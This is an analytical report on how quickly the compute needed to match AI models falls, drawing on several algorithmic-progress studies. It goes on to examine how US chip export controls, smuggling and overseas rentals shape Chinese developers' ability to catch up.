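The hardware rate comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which reports that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. As a more recent check, the GPT-2 retraining prices show that operations per dollar rose about 1.3x a year between 2019 and January 2026. Using 1.3x changes the 3.2 years to 3.4 and hardly changes the lower rows. The uncertainty about algorithms affects the results far more. As before, these prices leave out experiments and staff.

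### Estimating the rate from past models

New models usually outperform older ones partly because their developers used more compute. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers have to separate that effect from the effect of better methods.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

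loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, so that effective N and effective D each grow by a fixed factor every year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss is divided each year by the product of the two factors. If effective parameters grew 1.5x a year and effective data 2x, a developer could match last year's loss with a third of the compute.

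They fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The compute requirement halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8x reduction a year (range: 1.8x to 5.3x), the source of the often quoted figure of 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, 2–6x.

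The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In practice, a developer with more compute may also have better methods, and the equation can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, discusses this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it potentially devastating. He reports that, by the researcher Parker Whitfill's calculation, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

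A later study replaced loss with benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's score to its training compute:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The equivalent saving in compute is:

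e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply algorithmic progress of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, so compute helps it less. The calculation therefore attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Across the three generations, the uncertainty range is 1x to 50x a year.

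### The cheapest model at each level

Both of these studies try to measure the quality of methods in general. A developer who wants to match a fixed level of performance needs a simpler measure, the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Aaron Scher estimates this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

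Scher took benchmark scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and so on. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that threshold. The median reduction across thresholds was 16x per year, and a weighted average was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

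Each line is based on two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The 30,000x line raises the average a great deal, and without it Scher's weights give about 25x. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less, but training had not become many times more efficient in that week. The line stays steep without Grok 3, but choosing the lowest compute figures also selects figures that are too low because of errors. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200x because the database understated the compute of a couple of models.

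Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series provide a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. That rate is equivalent to a 40x saving a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and uses so many more tokens that it costs users more to run. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests. For both reasons, Scher's numbers probably overstate how fast the total cost of a given ability falls. His overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x. A commenter who considered the method unreliable still expected the compute needed for one level of ability to fall about 13-fold in a year.

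The choice of threshold also affects the estimated savings. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, later methods appear to save little compute if the threshold is easy to reach, because early methods could reach it with only a little more. The savings look enormous for a hard threshold, which early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach.

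### Savings that appear only in large runs

In the equations of both studies by Ho and colleagues, a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using small language models of up to 29 million parameters. They removed improvements one at a time, as Wu had done with KataGo.

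Most of the improvements tested saved less than half the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied. Adding published estimates for three untested changes (mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens) would raise the total to a factor of about 76. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

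The missing factor could come from methods that save more in larger runs. The most important is the transformer, which replaced an earlier type of network called the LSTM. To reach an easy target, which takes a modern transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching to an early transformer would save a factor of 352. They made a similar calculation for the 2022 rule on balancing parameters and data, which gave 3.7x. Everything else contributed 2.6x:

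352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400x, or about 2.1x a year

For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the compute saving from new methods over the same period might be 20x, which is less than the 32x assumed for ten years of better hardware. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained much more from new methods than those with small budgets.

A high rate of algorithmic progress in the past may be a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to match a current model will fall. A follower who wants to match GPT-4, for example, can't save compute by switching to transformers, because GPT-4 already is one. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, only because the runs get larger, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

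The main doubt about this result is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Developers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The GPT-2 record is consistent with slow progress at small scale, since the FLOP requirement fell only about 1.6x a year. But the LSTM result can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 with an eleventh of the compute and both are transformers.

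The bias toward large runs may also reflect developers' goals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers whose compute stays limited might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

### Better data and stronger teachers

Ho found it hard to believe that better algorithms alone could explain rates of around 10x a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks are not that different. Much of the improvement probably came from the training data.

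Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of model design and training data. They compared the designs of GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, and compared GPT-2's type of training text with a modern collection. The older text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The modern collection draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant.

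Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the same case for the industry as a whole, but sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, such as a new form of attention in DeepSeek's models and the growing use of the Muon optimizer. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, but they note that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by less than a factor of three, which suggests that filtering ordinary web pages can explain only part of the fall.

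Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save much more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% as much training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, just as AutoGo's total excluded KataGo's. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing performance without raising the highest performance anyone can reach.

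The studies differ partly because they treat distilled models differently. In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to find out how much a model's own training compute contributed. Scher included them because followers will use them.

### Which rate to use

| Study | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8–5.3x) |
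| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given benchmark score, without distilled models | 6x (1–50x) |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | Pretraining compute for a given loss, from experiments and extrapolation | 2.1x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | The same, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 1.3x |
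| Epoch AI's review | Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training | 10x (2–50x) |

Agreement between estimates can be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known figures of 3x or 4x a year refer to different things. One is the 2024 estimate for pretraining, another is a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate of efficiency progress to model whether AI research could accelerate itself, and found that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

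GPT-3 provides a rough test of how fast the compute requirement falls. Repeating its training on rented A100s would cost about $1.2 million. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 3x a year for the six years since 2020, a model as good as GPT-3 would now cost about $1,600 on the same chips. At 6x a year, it would cost $26. That is less than the $40 it takes to match GPT-2, a much weaker model, so the requirement for matching GPT-3 can't have fallen 6x a year for the whole period. At 1.6x a year, the rate for GPT-2, the cost would be about $72,000. A direct comparison of models also suggests a moderate rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ho derives a saving of 2–5x a year from the GPT models' MMLU results.

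Algorithmic progress may have been faster since 2023, when distillation and reasoning training became common, and faster for larger models. A range of 3x to 16x a year seems reasonable for a follower trying to match a recent frontier model. The $100 million run would then cost $1 million after one and a half to three years. With Ho's wider range of 2x to 50x, this would take between one and four and a half years.

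### Why the leader can stay ahead

The cost of an old model can fall a hundredfold without followers catching up. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a model in which hardware turns dollars into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect), which benefits the largest spender as much as anyone.

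The 2025 equation from Ho and colleagues can quantify this. In the table below, a leader spends $100 million on each training run and a follower spends $1 million. Algorithms improve 6x a year and hardware 1.4x, and both developers have access to all improvements. The scores are relative to the leader's first model.

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | Leader, constant budget | Follower, constant budget | Leader, budget growing 2.4x a year |
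|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | $12 million | +0.36 | −0.42 | +0.50 |
| 2 | $1.4 million | +0.72 | −0.06 | +1.01 |
| 3 | $170,000 | +1.07 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
| 4 | $20,000 | +1.43 | +0.66 | +2.02 |

The cost of matching the first model falls by a factor of 5,000 in four years, but the gap between two developers with constant budgets stays at 0.77 points. This is because the leader always has 100 times as much compute, and k × ln(100) = 0.77. The gap is about three quarters of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The follower passes the leader's first model after 2.2 years but remains 2.2 years behind the leader.

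Leaders have increased their budgets over time. If the leader's spending grows 2.4x a year, as the cost of the largest runs did after 2016, the gap widens to 1.36 points by the fourth year. The leader then gains 0.50 points a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for real frontier models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same pattern in compute rather than dollars. It estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about 4x a year and that algorithmic progress adds a factor of about 6x. Together, these raise a leader's effective compute about 24x a year, while a follower with a fixed cluster gets only the 6x from algorithmic progress.

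The table can't predict the size of a real gap because it leaves out two of the complications above, which would change the gap in opposite directions. If new methods save more compute in large runs, the leader gains more from them than the follower, and the gap grows. Distillation helps only the follower, so it narrows the gap.

### When the lead stops mattering

The leader's advantage disappears if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can add almost nothing. Suppose a score above +0.50 were useless in the example above. With constant budgets, the leader would reach that level after 1.4 years and the follower after 3.6, after which their models would be equally useful. The limit can also be practical, as with an app that has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands and gains nothing from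 a larger vocabulary.

However, followers can't always compete, even when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that by the time followers reach it, an early leader may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave. Where developers compete directly, as in financial trading, even a very small advantage can be worth a lot.

In other cases, a model's absolute level of capability matters, even if the leader keeps its advantage. If a model that can help design a biological weapon costs $100 million to train, few groups can afford one. At the rates in the table, the cost falls to $10,000 after 4.3 years, so many more groups can afford one, although the leader's models are far better by then. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. They are less hopeful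 about biology, where even a stronger model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped create.

Reducing the compute needed for training also weakens rules based on compute. *The Closing Window* explains that a government that monitors training runs above a certain size has to keep lowering the limit as dangerous models take less compute to train. Eventually, small clusters that nobody monitors are enough to train them. If a single consumer GPU could train such a model, controlling compute would probably no longer work.

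### Published and secret methods

The table assumes that both developers can use every new method. This is true of published methods such as Muon, which anyone can use without repeating the experiments behind it. A secret method lowers costs only for the company that has it, until someone leaks it, an employee takes it to a competitor, or another group discovers it independently.

Leading companies now publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which described the model's architecture, data and algorithms, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which revealed almost nothing about them. Some companies also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than competitors can buy.

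*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure how much secrecy matters by separating the effects of scale, shared progress and each developer's private techniques. Private techniques matter less at the frontier, but among smaller and cheaper models they contribute about as much to efficiency as shared techniques do. If only half of a 6x yearly efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, therefore reached other developers, their efficiency would improve by √6, or about 2.4x, a year. The $100 million run would then take 3.7 years to reach $1 million instead of 2.2. This is a pessimistic case, because it assumes that secret methods never spread.

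If a secret method leaks, followers gain only the advantage that method gave the leader. In the example, a private method that saves a factor of six adds 0.30 points to the leader's score. A leak would immediately remove that part of the lead, but the 0.77 points from the larger budget would remain. Followers can gain much more from the model itself. If a company hides its methods but sells access to the model, others can still distill it. If the company publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, other groups can run the model without paying for any training.

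## How chip export controls change the cost of catching up

Matching an old model gets cheaper over time, but a developer still needs chips to train on. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. The restrictions make almost no difference to someone repeating KataGo's training run, and little to someone repeating DeepSeek-V3's. They matter far more to a company that wants to train at frontier scale, where the number of chips it can get matters more than their price.

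### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The American rules classify a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it below the bandwidth threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

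In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, which extended the controls to the H800. The new rule used both TPP and performance per square millimetre of chip. One of its thresholds was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP per second | TPP | Link speed, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second | Position in China |
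|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Controlled since October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The 2023 rule also barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies could therefore use chips they could not buy at home by renting them in Malaysia or Singapore, and both countries became leading importers of AI chips.

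American policy on the H20 changed repeatedly in 2025. In April, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales there. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, formalized the policy on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse such exports, but now reviews them case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes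 per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent laboratory must test samples in the United States.

#### What has reached China

In mid-July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences for the H200 but that deliveries were still negligible. The first known deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

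Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

A much larger number of H200s may be just outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's revenue from licensed Hopper products. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales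 or the reported number is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why or for how long.

#### The remote-access rule

BIS closed the rental route on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. In H100s, the limit is:

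12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among several sites. Operators that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies that have their headquarters in the United States or an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

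In December 2026, a Chinese company can apply for H200s or H20s, but it needs a supplier willing to ship and permission from both the US and Chinese governments. It has almost no legal way to buy Blackwell chips, and without a licence it can rent only a small cluster abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rental rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, but expects BIS to clarify this.

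### Price, speed and number

Export controls can raise the price of a chip-second and lower the speed of each chip, which are both terms in the cost formula. A developer who is willing to wait can recover from both effects.

The 25% charge on the H200 raises the cost of a run by at most a quarter, or $1.4 million for a run like V3's. In the previous section's examples, better algorithms and hardware together made a fixed level of performance 4.2 or 8.4 times cheaper each year. At those rates, waiting five to eight weeks makes up for the charge.

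An H100 performs 6.7 times as many operations per second as an H20. If an H20 cost half as much as an H100, each operation would cost 3.3 times as much on the H20, a setback equivalent to about seven months of progress at the faster rate. The H20's disadvantage is much smaller when a model generates text, because the chip then spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The 2023 export limits therefore hindered pretraining more than they hindered serving users or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

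Under a fixed performance limit, followers also lose some of the benefit of new hardware. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is more than twice as fast as an H200, but its TPP of about 36,000 is far above the January limit. Suppose a Chinese developer had to keep using H200s at an unchanged price while algorithms improved threefold a year. The cost of a $100 million run would then take 4.2 years to fall to $1 million, instead of 3.2. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would take 2.6 years instead of 2.2.

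#### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips matters because a follower can't wait indefinitely for a run to finish. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

chips = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8,640,000)

| Run | FLOP | H100s or H200s | H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2019 | 10²¹ | 0.3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 965 | 6,450 |
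| Estimate for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 978,000 |

KataGo's training run is far too small for the controls to affect. Wu used about 27 V100s for 19 days, which is equivalent to five V100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, two or three would have been enough over those 100 days. A single H100 would finish the run in 29 days. The V100 has a TPP of only 2,000, below every threshold mentioned so far.

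A run like V3's is also hard to prevent. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without a licence could finish such a run in 127 days. One of the internet companies with 10,000 H200s could perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, ten times V3's pretraining compute and more than the estimate for GPT-4.

The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it gives a rough idea of the scale at which controls can constrain developers. A run of that size would take 53 years on the licence-free cluster and four years on 10,000 H200s. The developer could instead wait until better methods reduced the compute needed to what 10,000 chips can do in 100 days. The wait would be about two and a half years if the requirement fell threefold each year, one and a half years if it fell sixfold, and one year if it fell sixteenfold. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score in much less time, so a limit on chips doesn't always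 cause as long a delay as this arithmetic implies.

Experiments raise the number of chips needed. MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI used between 10% and 23% of their research compute on final runs. At those shares, a developer that made one V3-size run a year would need between 1,200 and 2,800 H100s working all year, and one that made a Grok 4-size run would need between 177,000 and 417,000. These figures exclude the chips that serve users.

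### Where Chinese developers get their compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on IFP's study, says that before the remote-access rule, the institute expected this figure to reach 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total.

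The current total is more than 30 times what the largest run in the table needs, but the chips belong to many companies, differ in type and are mostly used for other work. The total is also uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by counting chips, and a separate estimate based on demand was nearly the same. The stated confidence in this figure was only to within a factor of ten.

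#### Stockpiles and smuggling

Companies bought large numbers of chips before each new rule. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Press reports in early 2025 put DeepSeek's holdings at about 50,000 Hopper chips, 24 times as many as it used for V3's final run, though the company has not confirmed this. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stockpiles. Stockpiles delay the effect of a new rule, but the chips become less useful as American companies move to faster ones.

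IFP estimates that smuggled chips account for 22% of China's compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the share at about a third. Documented shipments are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that analyses trade records, traced about $8 million of chips through Chinese universities and research institutes and $13.4 million through other Asian countries. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 700 chips in total. Shell companies form a larger category and hide who owns the hardware. The high estimates may therefore still be right, but they depend more on inference than on counted chips.

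A study by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found numerical patterns in the published weights of six leading models from four Chinese laboratories that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. The laboratories could not legally import these chips, so if the finding is correct, they must have rented or smuggled them.

#### Renting abroad

IFP estimates that rented data centres supply 24% of China's compute, while ChinaTalk estimates about a fifth. Rented chips are disproportionately important for training because they are usually in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, a third of China's total for that purpose.

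Before the new rule, using these data centres could be as simple as sending the training data abroad. China Digital Times' *As Export Controls Fuel Domestic Innovation, China’s AI Industry Closes Gap* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The rule has already disrupted this business. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* says that Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia and that some distributors now refuse to supply anyone who rents computing power to Chinese companies, even below the legal limit.

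Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were considering using American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China (*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in Hindustan Times). The insiders thought large enough clusters would be hard to find this way. A cluster of 100,000 chips is harder to hide behind an intermediary than a small one because it needs a site with its own large power supply.

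#### Huawei

Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, says it has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems into operation. Each system can hold 384 chips, which together perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second at peak. A thousand full systems would match the peak speed of about 300,000 H100s, twice the number in the Grok 4 example. However, the systems belong to many customers, and peak speed doesn't show whether they can sustain a long training run.

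Huawei can't quickly make up for the loss of foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, which the United States put under export controls in December 2024. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make one generation of it, but only a fifth of the output is usable. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, also has limited capacity and trouble obtaining advanced tools.

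DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If it succeeds at a scale well above V3's, that will be much stronger evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than Huawei's published speeds.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. He said this before V3 made the company famous for needing few chips.

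Larger companies have since made similar statements. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes him saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its chip shortage could worsen over the next two years and that it would train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary.

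Smaller laboratories have fewer chips in reserve. If Moonshot AI lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This is plausible given the size of its models. Pretraining Kimi K3 in 100 days would take 2,900 to 5,900 H100s, based on the 1–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated earlier. That is four to eight times what the company may now rent without a licence.

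Lin also reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and that one source blamed the restrictions for a possible delay into 2027. The rule can have caused little of the initial delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and a model due that month should have finished pretraining long before. American companies' efforts to block distillation are a more likely cause of short delays, because distillation is used in the later stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of rented compute to affect mainly the large pretraining runs for future flagship models.

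The shortage affects some AI businesses more than others. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes the founder of an education company who sees little effect on firms that build applications, because most don't train their own models and the rest need less powerful hardware.

### The dispute over whether the controls work

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and urged Washington to relax them before Chinese rivals took the market. Others point to DeepSeek's success as evidence that restrictions don't matter or force Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei argued the opposite in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Like Huang, he has a commercial interest in the question, since his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

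#### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

V3 is weak evidence that developers can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which are as fast as H100s and were legal for Nvidia to sell until October 2023. The run showed that the 2022 rule was badly designed, because it limited the speed of the links between chips but not the speed of the chips themselves. The run was also so small that even a much stricter rule could hardly have stopped it.

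If DePue is right that several of the leading Chinese models of 2026 were trained on Blackwell chips, those models suggest that enforcement was weak, not that developers can do without American chips. Chinese companies obtained nearly half of their compute by renting or smuggling, so the record up to November 2026 provides little evidence of what strict controls would have done.

The claim that scarcity encourages efficiency has more support. DeepSeek designed its DualPipe schedule to work around the H800's slow links and might not have bothered if its chips had been better connected. But most of V3's saving over Llama 3.1 came from its mixture-of-experts design, which American companies also use, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips. Scarcity also takes up engineering time. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, says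 limited compute forces companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions.

#### Does efficiency help the leader as much?

Amodei mainly argued that a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a better model. He regarded V3 as roughly in line with the usual fall in costs and expected American companies to reinvest their savings in larger runs. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the study by Pilz and colleagues, made a similar argument in early 2025. He added that the controls would take time to have an effect because Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought before the rules tightened.

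The evidence since DeepSeek published V3's methods in December 2024 mostly suggests that efficiency gains have not favoured followers. If they had, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier should have closed, but open-weight models remained several months behind throughout 2025 and 2026.

The size of the gap is harder to explain by compute alone. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while Chinese models are six and a half months behind. If the leaders' effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the estimate given earlier, and a follower always has a sixteenth as much, the expected lag is:

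ln(16) ÷ ln(24) ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months

Distillation could explain the four-month difference, since it gives followers some of the benefit of the leaders' compute. IFP also considers distillation a key reason for the narrow gap. Public benchmarks may also overstate the followers' performance. Comparisons with private tests suggest that the true lag is nearly twice as long, in which case compute alone would explain most of it.

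#### Experiments and users

Evidence from 2026 also supports the argument that developers need chips for more than final training runs. Tencent and Alibaba could easily assemble the roughly one thousand chips needed for a run like V3's, yet both say they are short of compute. They also have to run experiments, serve customers and train larger models.

Amodei predicted that the most capable systems of 2026–2027 would require millions of chips and argued that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. By IFP's count, Chinese companies have since reached a combined 4.6 million H100-equivalents despite the controls. But that compute is spread across the country's developers, while several American companies can each build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

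#### Do controls help Huawei?

Huang also argues that the controls speed up China's move to its own chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But their share also rises when foreign chips disappear from the market, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more compute.

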